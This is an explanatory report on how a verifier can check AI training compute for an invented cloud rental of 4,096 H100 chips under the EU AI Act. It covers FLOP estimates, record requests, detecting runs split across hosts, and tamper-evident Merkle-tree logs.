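A modifier that becomes a provider must document the changes it made, adopt a copyright policy for the new training data and publish a summary of that data. If the original model has "systemic risk", which the Act presumes for models above 10²⁵ FLOP, the modifier must also notify the Commission, and assess and reduce the risks of the new model.

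#### An example with the original figure

Suppose that one of the customer's "small" training runs was a fine-tuning of the model it serves, and that the run used 1.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP. The model's developer says that the original training took 6 × 10²⁴. The share is

(1.5 × 10²⁴) / (6 × 10²⁴) = 0.25

This is below one third, so the customer would probably not become a provider. It could have used up to 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP without exceeding that threshold.

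That answer could be wrong, because the European Commission accepts estimates of training compute that are accurate to within 30 per cent. If the customer's true figure was 30 per cent higher than its estimate and the developer's was 30 per cent lower, the share would be 1.95 / 4.2, or 46 per cent. With the errors reversed, it would be 13 per cent. The verifier should therefore ask both companies how they made their estimates and how far off they might be.

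#### An example without it

If the developer won't disclose its figure, the customer must first try to estimate it. This is often possible when a model's size and amount of training data are public. One of the Commission's examples is a language model with 3.8 billion weights trained on 3.3 trillion tokens (pieces of text), which works out at about 7.5 × 10²² FLOP.

If they cannot be expected to know the original figure and cannot estimate it, customers use a substitute threshold. This is one third of 10²⁵ FLOP (about 3.3 × 10²⁴) for a model with systemic risk, and one third of 10²³ FLOP (about 3.3 × 10²²) for any other general-purpose model. The Commission uses 10²³ FLOP as a rough lower limit for calling a model general-purpose.

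The original model in the example was trained with less than 10²⁵ FLOP, and the Commission has not classed it as having systemic risk. The substitute threshold is therefore 3.3 × 10²² FLOP, and the customer's fine-tuning run is 45 times that. The customer now meets the test for becoming a provider, although neither the model nor the fine-tuning has changed.

The customer has a good reason to find the real figure, because a third of it will usually be higher than the substitute. Most general-purpose models took more than 10²³ FLOP to train, and most models with systemic risk took more than 10²⁵. There are exceptions because the Commission can classify a model as having systemic risk based on its capabilities, even when its compute is below the usual threshold.

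But the customer has no clear right to the figure. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the documentation that developers must prepare for the AI Office, which enforces these rules for the Commission, includes the compute they used. The FAQ does not list compute in the separate documentation that developers must give to companies building on their models. A regulator may therefore know the original figure while the customer is still using the substitute. Developers of open-source models are generally exempt from both kinds of documentation unless the model has systemic risk. Developers of models on the market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply.

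#### What counts as training compute

A host's total cannot be used directly in this calculation, because the European Commission counts only some of the compute. For models without systemic risk, it counts the compute that directly contributed to changing the weights and excludes evaluations and failed experiments.

For models with systemic risk, the count is cumulative and also includes the compute used to generate private synthetic data, which is training material that another model wrote. If a company generates 100 samples and trains on the best ten, it must count the compute for all 100. Generating those samples is inference, so a customer could truthfully say that most of its chips were running an existing model and still have to count part of that work as training. The verifier needs to know how the customer used the model's output, which hardware readings won't show.

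#### What changed in 2026

The one-third rule appears not to have changed in 2026. The EU amended the AI Act in July, but the changes described in Mondaq's *EU AI Act News* mainly concern high-risk AI systems and include no new threshold for fine-tuning. CADE's *European Commission clarifies obligations for general-purpose AI models under AI Act* summarises a later AI Office document, under which a modifier's duties may depend on how far it changed the model and who has operational control of the result. The 2025 guidelines already hinted at this. When a customer fine-tunes a model through the developer's online service, control of the weights is an important factor in deciding which of them made the modification.

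Enforcement has changed much more. Stan (2026) reported in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to evaluate models, restrict their access to the market, and fine providers up to 3 per cent of global turnover or €15 million. It can also request information from providers. That power may be awkward to use here, because a customer that says its fine-tuning used 25 per cent of the original model's training compute will deny being a provider, and the host that could check the figure is not a provider either.

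The substitute threshold for models with systemic risk could also change, since it is defined as a third of the general threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP. *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (LexisNexis, 2026) lists a review of the general threshold among the Commission's priorities for the year. Bertuzzi (2026) reported in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that by April the Commission had not committed to a change, although experts and EU governments had urged one. If the Commission raised the general threshold to 10²⁶ FLOP, the substitute would rise to 3.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

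### A minimum data request for the 4,096 chips

The verifier in the invented case could send the following request before the rental starts. It lists only records that test a particular claim.

| Record | Who supplies it | Fields and units | Time resolution | Keep for | Claim it tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identity | Host | Registration number, ultimate parent, account and project IDs | At signing and at each change | 5 years | The named customer received the compute |
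| Chip inventory | Host | Server ID, chip serial number, chip model, site, firmware version | At handover, after each repair and at the end | 5 years | The rental consisted of 4,096 H100s |
| Deliveries | Chip maker and any wholesale cloud | Serial numbers or server IDs, recipient, dates | Each delivery | 5 years | The host's inventory is complete |
| Allocation | Host | Server ID, project ID, start and end times | To the second | 5 years | The customer had 8,847,360 chip-hours |
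| Status | Host | In use, idle or under repair; repair ticket number | Each change | 5 years | Missing hours were idle time or repairs |
| Chip activity | Host, or customer if the host cannot read it | Core use (%), memory traffic (GB per second), power (watts) | One-minute averages, with one-second readings for selected hours | 12 months after the rental | The declared amount and kind of work are plausible |
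| Server power | Host | Watts entering each server | One-minute averages | 12 months after the rental | The chip activity readings are plausible |
| Internal traffic | Host | Bytes through each switch port, switch ID | One-minute totals | 12 months after the rental | The servers were not all working on one large training run |
| External traffic | Host | Bytes entering and leaving the cluster | One-minute totals | 12 months after the rental | The cluster was serving users |
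| Job list | Customer | Job ID, kind of work, model, servers, start and end times, estimated FLOP, use of any synthetic data | Each job | 5 years | Every training run was small |
| Original training compute | Model developer | FLOP, method of estimation, error margin (%) | Once per model | 5 years | Fine-tuning stayed below one third of the original |

The customer's job list is the easiest record to falsify, but the verifier needs it because a busy server could be running almost any workload. If the customer says that 64 servers spent three days on a small training run, the verifier can check whether those servers were in use, how heavily they were used and whether they exchanged data.

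The start and end times matter because a total doesn't show how quickly the customer could compute. Heim and colleagues want hosts to estimate that speed as well as the total, to catch customers that split a training run between hosts. A record of how many chips the customer had at once can reveal a cluster large enough for a big run, even if the customer's total at that host is modest.

One-minute readings are detailed enough for checking totals and take little storage. For 4,096 chips over 90 days, each field produces about 531 million readings, or roughly 4 gigabytes at eight bytes per reading. One-minute readings may be too coarse for telling training from inference, because a single training step can last only a few seconds and averaging over a minute hides the pattern of steps. One-second readings would take about 255 gigabytes per field. The host could keep each one for 30 days, while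 the verifier picks some hours at random for longer storage. The customer should not know in advance which hours the verifier will pick.

The five-year period follows US export regulations, which require companies to keep records that long. Detailed readings reveal more about the customer's methods, so the host should delete them sooner, unless a dispute is open. Deleting them twelve months after the rental leaves time for suppliers to send late information. If the rental began in December 2026, it would end in March 2027, about five months before developers of older models must have their EU documentation ready.

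The verifier does not need all the records at once. Heim and colleagues suggest that regulators could see high-level usage data on request, while detailed records stay confidential unless enforcement or a court case requires them. In the invented case, the host could send the identity, inventory, allocation and status records every month and keep the minute-by-minute readings. The verifier would ask for the readings from particular days if something in the monthly records looked wrong, and from a few random days if nothing did.

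The request also leaves out the model's weights, the customer's code, its users' names and the text of their requests, so the records are not enough to confirm which model was running. A customer could serve a secretly trained model under the name of an existing one and still fill in every row of the table without contradiction, as long as it had trained that model somewhere else.

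## Calculating how much compute was used

The host's records show that the rental in the invented case used 8,847,360 chip-hours, but the legal thresholds are in FLOP. Heim and colleagues describe two ways to convert chip-hours into FLOP. A theoretical estimate combines the rented chips' peak performance with an assumed utilization rate. An empirical estimate replaces that assumption with measurements from the machines.

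### The theoretical estimate

The theoretical estimate multiplies four numbers:

FLOP = number of chips × seconds of use × peak speed × utilisation

Peak speed is the chip's theoretical maximum number of operations per second. Utilisation is the share of that speed that the software achieves. It stays well below 100 per cent because parts of the chip wait for data from memory or for an earlier calculation to finish. The European Commission accepts this formula under the AI Act. If the number of chips changes during a run, the developer can calculate each period separately and add the results.

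In the invented case, 4,096 chips were available for 90 days, or 7,776,000 seconds. An H100's peak speed is about 989 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, the usual format for training. (The TPP calculation used almost the same number for something else, multiply-accumulates on 8-bit numbers.) The ceiling is therefore

4,096 × 7,776,000 × 989 × 10¹² ≈ 3.15 × 10²⁵ FLOP

At 40 per cent utilisation, the total is about 1.26 × 10²⁵.

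| Input | Record that supplies it | Likely error |
|---|---|---|
| Number of chips | Chip inventory, allocation records | Very small if the inventory is honest |
| Time | Allocation and status records | Small: 20 servers under repair for a week are 0.3% of the chip-hours |
| Peak speed | Chip model from the host, number format from the customer | A factor of two if the format is wrong |
| Utilisation | None; the verifier assumes a value | Up to a factor of three |

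Utilisation is the least certain input. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the Commission's research centre, reports that language-model training typically achieves between 20 and 60 per cent. For the invented rental, that range gives a total of between 6.3 × 10²⁴ and 1.89 × 10²⁵ FLOP. The total passes the EU threshold of 10²⁵ at about 32 per cent, so the verifier's assumption can decide which side it falls on. Utilisation is often lower when serving a model than when training one, because a chip that generates text one token at a time spends much of its time fetching weights from memory. If the customer's declaration is true, 40 per cent may therefore be too high.

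### Number formats and sparsity

An H100 handles 8-bit numbers about twice as fast as 16-bit numbers. The shorter format lets the same chips do more operations in 90 days, though training a given model on given data still takes the same number of operations. The Commission counts operations in all formats equally, whereas TPP gives more weight to those on longer numbers. A customer that switched to 8-bit training could therefore reach 10²⁵ FLOP in as little as half the time, although the real gain is usually smaller because some steps still need longer numbers.

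An invoice does not show which number format was used, so the verifier has to ask the customer. If a chip ran work in several formats at once, Erben and colleagues recommend assuming that all the work used the shortest one. This may overstate the total, but it will not cause the verifier to miss a large run.

Sparsity can cause a similar error. Some chips can skip half the multiplications in a model if the developer has set half its weights to zero in a fixed pattern. Nvidia advertises doubled speeds for such models by counting the skipped multiplications as if the chip had done them, so a verifier who copies the larger number from the product sheet will double the estimate. Erben and colleagues recommend counting only operations on nonzero weights.

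| Assumptions for 4,096 H100s over 90 days | Peak speed (trillion per second) | Utilisation | Total FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16-bit, ceiling | 989 | 100% | 3.15 × 10²⁵ |
| 16-bit, low | 989 | 20% | 6.3 × 10²⁴ |
| 16-bit, middle | 989 | 40% | 1.26 × 10²⁵ |
| 16-bit, high | 989 | 60% | 1.89 × 10²⁵ |
| 8-bit | 1,979 | 40% | 2.52 × 10²⁵ |
| 8-bit, with the sparse speed used by mistake | 3,958 | 40% | 5.04 × 10²⁵ |

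### The empirical estimate

Chips contain counters that record how many instructions they have executed. A host with software on the server can read these counters, sometimes with a tool from the chip maker, and they are the most direct evidence of how much arithmetic took place. The host can also estimate a chip's average speed by multiplying its peak speed by the fraction of time its arithmetic units were active.

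Nvidia's standard "GPU utilization" reading is unsuitable for this calculation because it measures the share of time in which the chip was running any program. A chip can show 100 per cent utilization while doing arithmetic at 40 per cent of its peak speed. If the verifier put 100 per cent into the formula, the result for the hypothetical rental would be the maximum possible, 3.15 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which is two and a half times the real total.

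A host that cannot read the counters must use less direct evidence. Memory traffic roughly indicates the number of operations if the verifier knows how many the software performs on each byte it fetches. Power draw rises when a chip is working, but not in proportion to its speed, so the host must first run known jobs on the same type of chip and record how much power they use. Traffic between servers shows which servers worked together, but not how much computation each one did. Heim and colleagues recommend combining these measurements.

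Total compute can be calculated without readings from every chip. Erben and colleagues point out that in a cluster of 100,000 chips some hardware fails about every half hour, which makes individual logs unwieldy. They suggest that regulators accept averages for the number of chips taking part, their utilisation and the running time. Detailed readings still help to check that the averages were reported honestly.

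Even accurate counters can give a higher total than the figure the law asks for. To save memory, training software often throws away intermediate results and calculates them again later. The counters include this repeated work, but the Commission leaves it out. The Commission also leaves out compute used to train a separate model that scored the new model's answers, or an older model whose output the new one learned from. That training may have run on the same rented chips, in which case the counters would include it too.

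### The two thresholds

The EU AI Act presumes systemic risk above 10²⁵ FLOP, and this threshold is in force. The Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) says the duties of general-purpose model developers took effect in August 2025. The July 2026 amendments did not change that schedule, according to National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

*Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026) notes that the threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP in the 2023 US executive order has had no effect since the next administration rescinded the order in January 2025. A threshold that high would also miss many models. Most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026 took less than 10²⁶ FLOP to train, some of them far less, according to Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, whom the Chinese technology site IT之家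 cited that December in *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*.

At 40 per cent utilisation, a customer would need about eight rentals like the one in the invented case to reach 10²⁶ operations in 90 days.

The same formula can check Heim and colleagues' estimate that a run of 10²⁶ FLOP needs around 60,000 H100s for 90 days. They assumed 34 per cent utilisation. At 989 trillion operations per second, those inputs give

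60,000 × 7,776,000 × 989 × 10¹² × 0.34 ≈ 1.57 × 10²⁶ FLOP

The example's footnote gives no peak speed, but its other figures imply about 630 trillion operations per second. A slower version of the H100, sold as a plug-in card, has a peak of about 756 trillion. Using that speed would lower the result to 1.2 × 10²⁶ operations and explain part of the gap. At the standard H100's higher speed, about 38,000 chips would be enough, so a regulator who looked only at customers with 60,000 chips or more could miss a run of this size.

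### Working from the model instead

A verifier who knows the size of a model and the amount of training data can estimate its training compute without any records from the host:

FLOP ≈ 6 × number of weights × number of training tokens

For each token, the chips multiply by each weight and add the result to a total, which takes two operations per weight. Working out how to adjust the weights takes about four more, so training takes about six operations per weight for each token. The Commission accepts this formula for large language models that use all their weights on every token. Many recent models are "mixtures of experts", which use only some of their weights for each token, and Erben and colleagues count only the weights used. For a model that has 400 billion weights but uses 40 billion for each token, counting all the weights would overstate the compute tenfold.

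The formula leaves out some of the computation needed to process long texts, but the error is often small. For Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, Erben and colleagues compare the formula's result of 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP with a detailed calculation of 4.06 × 10²⁵. Both figures exceed the hypothetical rental's 16-bit ceiling. At 40 per cent utilisation, the customer would have needed about nine months to train such a model on its 4,096 chips.

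The customer could still have trained a large model on the rented chips, since a total of 1.26 × 10²⁵ FLOP is enough to train one with 70 billion weights on 30 trillion tokens. A much smaller model would add little to the total. One of the Commission's examples, a model with a billion weights, took 370,000 H100-hours to train, which is 4 per cent of the customer's chip-hours, or about 6.5 × 10²³ FLOP at 50 per cent utilisation.

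#### Comparing the two figures

Erben and colleagues found that the hardware and model methods give similar results when developers publish all the details. When researchers had to guess some of the inputs, the results still agreed within a factor of two. Erben and colleagues prefer the hardware method for regulation because model size and training data are often trade secrets. They suggest using the model method as a cross-check.

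Repeated calculations can explain part of a difference between the hardware figure and the formula's result. If the software ran the whole first step twice for every token, the chips performed eight operations per weight instead of six, and their counters would show a third more operations than the formula gives. Abandoned runs and a wrong estimate of utilisation are other innocent explanations, but undeclared work would also raise the hardware figure.

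The verifier can use a similar calculation for inference, which needs only the first two operations per weight. Suppose the customer says that nearly all of its compute, 1.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, went into serving a model with 70 billion weights. It must then have processed

1.2 × 10²⁵ / (2 × 70 × 10⁹) ≈ 86 trillion tokens

or nearly a trillion a day. If its records of users' requests show a tenth of that, most of the measured compute has no explanation yet.

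The Commission's 30 per cent error margin applies to both methods, and the developer must document its assumptions. A reported 1.26 × 10²⁵ FLOP could therefore mean an actual total anywhere from 8.8 × 10²⁴ to 1.64 × 10²⁵. The verifier can be confident that a run stayed below 10²⁵ only if the estimate is under about 7.7 × 10²⁴, and that it exceeded that figure only if the estimate is above about 1.43 × 10²⁵. For the invented rental, utilisation between 24 and 45 per cent gives an estimate between those two limits.

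### Why the total is only an upper limit

A single run on the rented chips cannot have used more compute than all the work done on them. If the customer's total is clearly below a threshold, the verifier can rule out a run above that threshold on those chips without knowing what kind of work the customer did. At 20 per cent utilisation, the hypothetical rental comes to 6.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, and an error of 30 per cent would still leave it below 10²⁵ FLOP.

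A total above the threshold proves much less, because it doesn't show how the customer divided the compute between jobs. The wiring plan can limit the possibilities. If the servers formed four separate groups of 1,024 chips, each group could have performed at most 7.9 × 10²⁴ FLOP at 16-bit precision, even at full utilisation, so no run confined to one group could have passed 10²⁵ FLOP.

The limit covers only work on these machines, not a model's whole history. When a developer starts from existing weights or merges several models, the Commission counts the compute used to train those earlier weights toward the cumulative total. If a customer brought in a model trained with 8 × 10²⁴ FLOP and added 3 × 10²⁴, the total would exceed the EU threshold, but the host's records would show only the 3 × 10²⁴.

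### Adding up accounts and hosts

A developer can also keep each host's total low by dividing a run between several accounts or hosts. *Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible* (Seferis and Fist, 2026) examines two ways of doing this. In a sequential split, the customer in the invented case could train on all 4,096 chips for 45 days, then copy the unfinished model to a second host and continue there for another 45. At 40 per cent utilisation, each host would record 6.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP of a run totalling 1.26 × 10²⁵. In a parallel split, the customer could rent 2,048 chips from each host for the full 90 days, and the two clusters would train copies of the same model on different data and regularly exchange updates.

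To catch both, Seferis and Fist propose that each host check every job's total compute, its speed and the capacity of the connections between its servers. The host would treat a job as possible training if it exceeded the threshold for any one of these measures. The threshold for total compute has to be far below the legal limit, or it would miss the pieces of a divided run. For a legal limit of 10²⁶ they suggest a threshold of 10²⁴, which the invented cluster would reach in about a week.

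The hosts, or a central body, then collect each customer's flagged jobs. They add up the compute of jobs that ran one after another, and of jobs that ran at the same time and exchanged more than a set amount of data. An inspector investigates the customer if the combined compute exceeds the legal limit, or if the combined speed is high enough to complete a run that large in less than three or four years. Seferis and Fist expect a model that takes longer than this to train to be out of date by the time it is finished.

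The speed needed to reach 10²⁶ FLOP in three years corresponds to about 2,700 H100s at 40 per cent utilisation, so the customer in the invented case would be over the limit from its first day. For the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP, the figure is only 270 chips, or 34 servers. Seferis and Fist accept false alarms because they expect few companies to be able to afford the largest training runs. That is reasonable for 10²⁶, but at 10²⁵ inspectors would visit many companies that only serve models.

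Disguising a job does not help the customer much against this method, since fake activity can add to the measured compute but never reduce it. Disguise may help more when the flagged customers are sorted. Rahman and Tajdari point out that the scheme relies on each host being able to tell whether its own chips are training a model.

#### How visible a parallel run would be

Clusters that train one model together have to send each other a lot of data. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) cites INTELLECT-1, a model trained over the internet by clusters that exchanged updates only once every 38 minutes. For a model with 70 billion weights stored as 16-bit numbers, one full update is 140 gigabytes. A cluster that sent one every 38 minutes would send about 480 terabytes over 90 days.

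Seferis and Fist think hosts would notice such large and regular transfers. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* is less optimistic, because developers can lengthen the intervals and make the pattern less obvious, and because detection will be difficult unless hosts share information. The second problem seems more serious, because a customer that serves users has a good reason to send data out of the cluster, so the volume alone proves little. But the customer has no obvious reason to send hundreds of terabytes to its own machines at another host, and the two hosts can discover such transfers by comparing records. Seferis and Fist rely on assumptions about what hosts can record, and have not tested their method on real records.

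They admit that it would fail if the parts of a model could train almost independently. A developer might train several "experts" at different hosts and combine them at the end, with hardly any traffic between the hosts before then. Under the Commission's rule on combined weights, the compute for all the parts would still count towards the total. Erben and colleagues had recommended counting only the largest part, while acknowledging that developers could use this to hide compute. To detect such a run, hosts would have to add up the compute for all the jobs a customer ran at the same time, whether or not the jobs exchanged data. That would catch the separate experts but produce more false alarms.

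#### What hosts would have to exchange

*Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (Egan and Heim, 2023) had already suggested that hosts share information about customers who spread their purchases across hosts. For the calculations above, each host would need to supply four kinds of data.

| Data from each host | What it is for |
|---|---|
| A code for the customer and one for its ultimate parent, the same at every host | Adding up accounts and sister companies |
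| Chip model, number of chips, start and end times | Finding jobs that overlapped or followed one another |
| Estimated FLOP and speed, with the number format and utilisation behind them | Making the hosts' totals comparable |
| Bytes sent to and received from other hosts | Finding clusters that worked on the same run |

Seferis and Fist suggest identifying customers by codes instead of names to protect their privacy. A plain hash of a customer's company registration number would be a poor code, because anyone could hash every number in the public register and look for a match. A central body could instead issue random codes and keep the list matching codes to names private. It could also receive the hosts' data directly, so competitors would not see each other's sales.

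The exchange would have to include fairly small hosts. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, warn that sites with perhaps 5,000 chips could together carry out a large training run. The invented cluster is smaller than that. The exchange would also have to cross borders, which Seferis and Fist consider the main obstacle because governments would need to agree on common rules. If a host stays outside the scheme, the verifier may still find the customer's payments to it. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (2026) recommends financial audits for this reason, and estimates that secretly developing a model on the scale of Llama 3.1 405B under a strict treaty would cost about $441 million.

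## Keeping usage logs that can be checked

The calculations so far rely on records that the host could rewrite before the verifier sees them. Cryptography can expose such rewriting with little overhead. But to find entries that were false from the start or never made, the verifier has to compare records kept by companies with different interests.

### One entry from the event to the audit

Suppose that on day 12 of the example rental, the host's scheduler (the program that assigns jobs to servers) starts a job on server 216. The scheduler writes a log entry with the server, the project, the event, the time, a sequence number and its own name. The logging system adds the time it received the entry, which helps the verifier spot an inaccurate clock.

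The logging system must then turn the entry into bytes in one fixed way, because any difference in formatting would change the hash. *Agent Flight Recorder* (Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner, 2026), a design for logging the actions of AI agents, uses a strict binary format because common text formats allow the same number to be written in several ways. The scheduler signs the result with its secret key. Keeping that key inside a chip makes it harder to steal.

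The logging system next links the entry to earlier ones in a hash chain, where each entry contains the hash of the one before it. If someone changes entry 500, its hash no longer matches the copy in entry 501. A forger can repair the mismatch by rewriting every later entry, so the host must regularly give the latest hash to an outsider, a step called anchoring. After that, even a complete rewrite will not match the outsider's copy.

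The host stores the full entry, and the outsider needs only the hash. *An Architecture for Trustworthy and Transparent Digital Supply Chains* (Birkholz, Delignat-Lavaud and colleagues, 2026), an internet standard for registers of signed statements, allows this when the data is too large or too sensitive to send. The register returns a signed receipt, which the verifier can check without contacting the register again. The host should add a random number to a short entry before hashing it. Otherwise, an outsider could guess the entry from its hash as easily as they could guess a company registration number from its hash.

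At the audit, the host discloses the entry, and the verifier checks it against the outsider's hash. If the host has lost the entry, the hash shows only that a record once existed. Bindschaedler and colleagues encrypt each entry with its own key, so an auditor with questions about three entries out of a thousand can open only those three. But anyone who obtains the key for a whole batch, for example through a court order, can read every entry in it.

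### A tree with four entries

Checking an old entry in a hash chain means recalculating the hash of every later entry. A Merkle tree avoids most of that work by hashing entries in pairs, then hashing the results in pairs, until a single "root" hash remains. *Certificate Transparency Version 2.0*, by Laurie, Messeri and Stradling, defines such a tree for public logs of the certificates that identify websites.

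In the example below, the host gives the verifier the root of a four-entry log on the evening of day 12. A month later, the host changes entry 3 from "training" to "inference". The hashes are made up and four characters long, while those produced by the widely used SHA-256 method have 64.

| Item | Hash on day 12 | Hash after the change |
|---|---|---|
| Entry 1: server 214 starts inference | 4f1a | 4f1a |
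| Entry 2: server 215 starts inference | 9c07 | 9c07 |
| Entry 3: server 216 starts training (later "inference") | b352 | 1de8 |
| Entry 4: server 217 goes in for repair | 60ae | 60ae |
| Entries 1 and 2 together | 27d4 | 27d4 |
| Entries 3 and 4 together | e81b | 5c93 |
| Root | 7a6f | c240 |

The new root, c240, doesn't match the 7a6f that the verifier already holds, so the verifier can see that the host changed the log.

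The verifier can check entry 3 without seeing the other three entries. The host supplies entry 3 and two hashes, 60ae and 27d4. The verifier hashes the entry to get b352, combines that with 60ae to get e81b, and combines the result with 27d4. If the answer is 7a6f, entry 3 was in the log on day 12.

A similar check shows that the host has only added to the log. After two entries, the root was 27d4. If the verifier kept that value, the host can later supply e81b, and the verifier can check that the two hashes together give 7a6f. A match shows that the first two entries haven't changed.

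These proofs stay short as the log grows. A log with one entry per server per minute would reach about 66 million entries over the rental, and proving any one of them would take 26 hashes, or 832 bytes. *Right to History* (2026) cites an older design by Crosby and Wallach that needed a 3-kilobyte proof for a log of 80 million events.

Bindschaedler and colleagues tested both structures by tampering with a log of 10,000 simulated events at ten positions. The hash chain alone caught nine of the ten edits and nine of the ten deletions. In each case it missed the change to the last event, because there was no later event to expose it. The hash chain and Merkle trees together caught every change. Nakrani (2026) reports in *AuditWeave* that a hash-chained log flagged every change in 2,000 random trials. Both results follow from the mathematics, so the tests mainly confirm that the software works.

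Keeping these logs takes little time or storage. In Bindschaedler and colleagues' tests, the full system typically took about 48 millionths of a second per event and stored 512 bytes. At that size, 66 million entries would fill about 34 gigabytes, and one computer could process them in hours.

### Who keeps the root

The root is useful only if the host cannot replace the outsider's copy. Bindschaedler and colleagues compare several ways to protect it, including a shared public log, a timestamping company and a public blockchain. They favour a blockchain when the parties to a dispute never agreed on a neutral record-keeper, and estimate that using one costs $2.30 per 100,000 events on a cheap network. In the invented case, the host knows who the verifier is before the rental begins, so it can send the roots directly to the verifier. Governments in a treaty could each keep a copy.

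Until the host sends a root, it can rewrite the newest entries without leaving a trace. It would have up to a day to do this with daily roots, but only an hour with hourly ones. Hourly roots for the whole rental would come to 2,160 hashes, or about 69 kilobytes, so the verifier has little reason to accept daily ones. The verifier should also ask for an explanation whenever a root arrives late.

A dishonest host could keep two logs, each consistent with its own roots, and show one to the verifier and the other to the customer. Laurie and colleagues warn that their checks don't detect this, so users have to trust whoever runs the log. The verifier and the customer can detect it by comparing the roots they received, unless the customer is helping the host deceive the verifier.

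Some systems described as tamper-evident lack this outside comparison. *The Acknowledgment Point Is the System* (2026) describes a log of AI policy decisions that has no public service or outside witnesses, and therefore classes it as local evidence. A verifier who is offered a "tamper-evident" log should ask who else holds the roots.

### What hashes cannot prove

A verifier wants to know that nobody has altered a log's entries since the host anchored them (integrity), that the entries were correct when the host made them (truth), and that the host left nothing out (completeness). Hashes and anchoring secure only integrity.

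A false entry still passes a hash check, and if a technician starts a job without using the scheduler, there is no entry to hash. Birkholz and colleagues acknowledge in their standard that organisations can register false statements, or register some statements while withholding others. Bindschaedler and colleagues exclude completeness from their system's goals, and warn that nobody can trust entries written after an attacker has taken over the machine.

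Numbering log entries in sequence helps a little, because a gap in the numbers reveals that someone removed an entry. It doesn't reveal an event that was never numbered. The verifier can do better by requiring an entry from every server every minute, even when the server is idle. For 512 servers, that makes exactly 66,355,200 entries over 90 days, so any missing entry is obvious. To hide a job, the host then has to write false entries, which records held by someone else may contradict.

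This requirement doesn't help with servers that the host never listed. It also relies on the host's word that machines reported as idle were in fact idle. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) proposes using a dedicated secure processor to confirm when chips were idle or offline.

### Comparing records kept by different parties

The verifier can test truth and completeness by looking for contradictions between records.

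| Records to compare | Who keeps them | What a mismatch may reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Job list and scheduler log | Customer; host | Jobs that the customer didn't declare |
| Scheduler log and bills | Host; customer's accounts department | Hours that the customer used but the host never billed |
| Scheduler log and power readings | Host; building operator or electricity supplier | Servers that worked while the log showed them idle |
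| Scheduler log and network traffic | Host; internet carriers | A "serving" job with hardly any traffic from users |
| Chip inventory and delivery records | Host; chip maker | Chips missing from the log altogether |

Agreement between two records is weak evidence that they are accurate if both come from the same source. A host's bills and its scheduler log may draw on one database, so a false entry there would appear in both. The customer's payment records are better evidence, at least if the customer and the host are not colluding.

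Power readings can test a claim that servers were idle. Suppose the log shows 40 of the 512 servers idle for a week. Every 95 busy servers draw roughly 1 megawatt, so those 40 would draw about 420 kilowatts when working. If they were idle, the cluster's draw of about 5.4 megawatts should have fallen by several hundred kilowatts. The building operator could see that drop on a meter for the cluster, but on a 100-megawatt site it would be hard to distinguish from changes in other customers' power use.

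Finer metering reduces this problem. Baker and colleagues suggest counting active chip-hours with an electricity meter on each server's power supply unit. Tamper-evident packaging and cameras would protect the meters. One meter per rack would be cheaper but less precise.

The inventory needs a physical check too. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* describes a 2026 US indictment of three men linked to the server maker Super Micro. They allegedly sent servers to China and showed inspectors non-working replicas with serial-number stickers. The paper recommends that inspectors test whether equipment works and look for tampered labels. Comparing the inventory with the power readings would also help, since a dummy server draws little or no power.

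The verifier should make these comparisons during the rental. The Cloud Security Alliance's *AICMv1.1 Auditing Guidelines for Cloud Service Providers (CSP)* (2026) call for independent audits at least once a year, but a 90-day rental could begin and end between two of them.

### Why honest records disagree

Clock errors can make two otherwise accurate records look contradictory. If a server's clock is two minutes behind, every job in its log starts and ends two minutes early. The total hours are still right, but the power meter will show the server working after its log shows it idle. A constant shift across all of a server's entries suggests a clock error, while mismatches only on certain nights need another explanation. Larger clock errors can also change the totals. For example, if the start of summer time adds an hour to one system's record of a job on all 4,096 chips, the records will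 differ by 4,096 chip-hours.

Maintenance takes up more time. An eight-hour shutdown of the whole cluster to update firmware accounts for 32,768 chip-hours, or 0.37 per cent of the rental. Maintenance notices and repair tickets should match the gaps in the usage logs, and the servers should have done no work during those gaps.

Failed chips account for few lost chip-hours. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* cites a study of 1,056 Nvidia A100 and H100 chips at a US supercomputing centre, where staff replaced about 0.45 per cent a year. At that rate, the invented cluster would need four or five replacements in 90 days. Even if each of five failures took an eight-chip server out of service for a week, the loss would be only 6,720 chip-hours. Faults that staff can fix without replacing a chip would add to that loss.

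Idle time is harder to judge because it takes two forms. A server waiting for its next job has no job in the log, so its hours count as unexplained. A server assigned to serve a model but with few requests at night counts as fully explained, although most of its capacity is free. A customer could use that spare capacity for hidden training without adding to the unexplained hours. To detect this, the verifier can look for chips that stay busy when users' traffic falls.

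### The unexplained 3 per cent

Scher and Thiergart describe the aim of this accounting as showing that too few unverified chip-hours remain for a violation. Suppose the declared jobs explain 97 per cent of the chip-hours in the invented case. About 265,000 remain, and at 40 per cent utilisation they are enough for

265,421 × 3,600 × 989 × 10¹² × 0.4 ≈ 3.8 × 10²³ FLOP

If the declared jobs are genuine, the verifier can rule out a run of more than 10²⁵ FLOP in the remaining hours, because even at full 8-bit speed the chips could perform only about 1.9 × 10²⁴ FLOP in that time.

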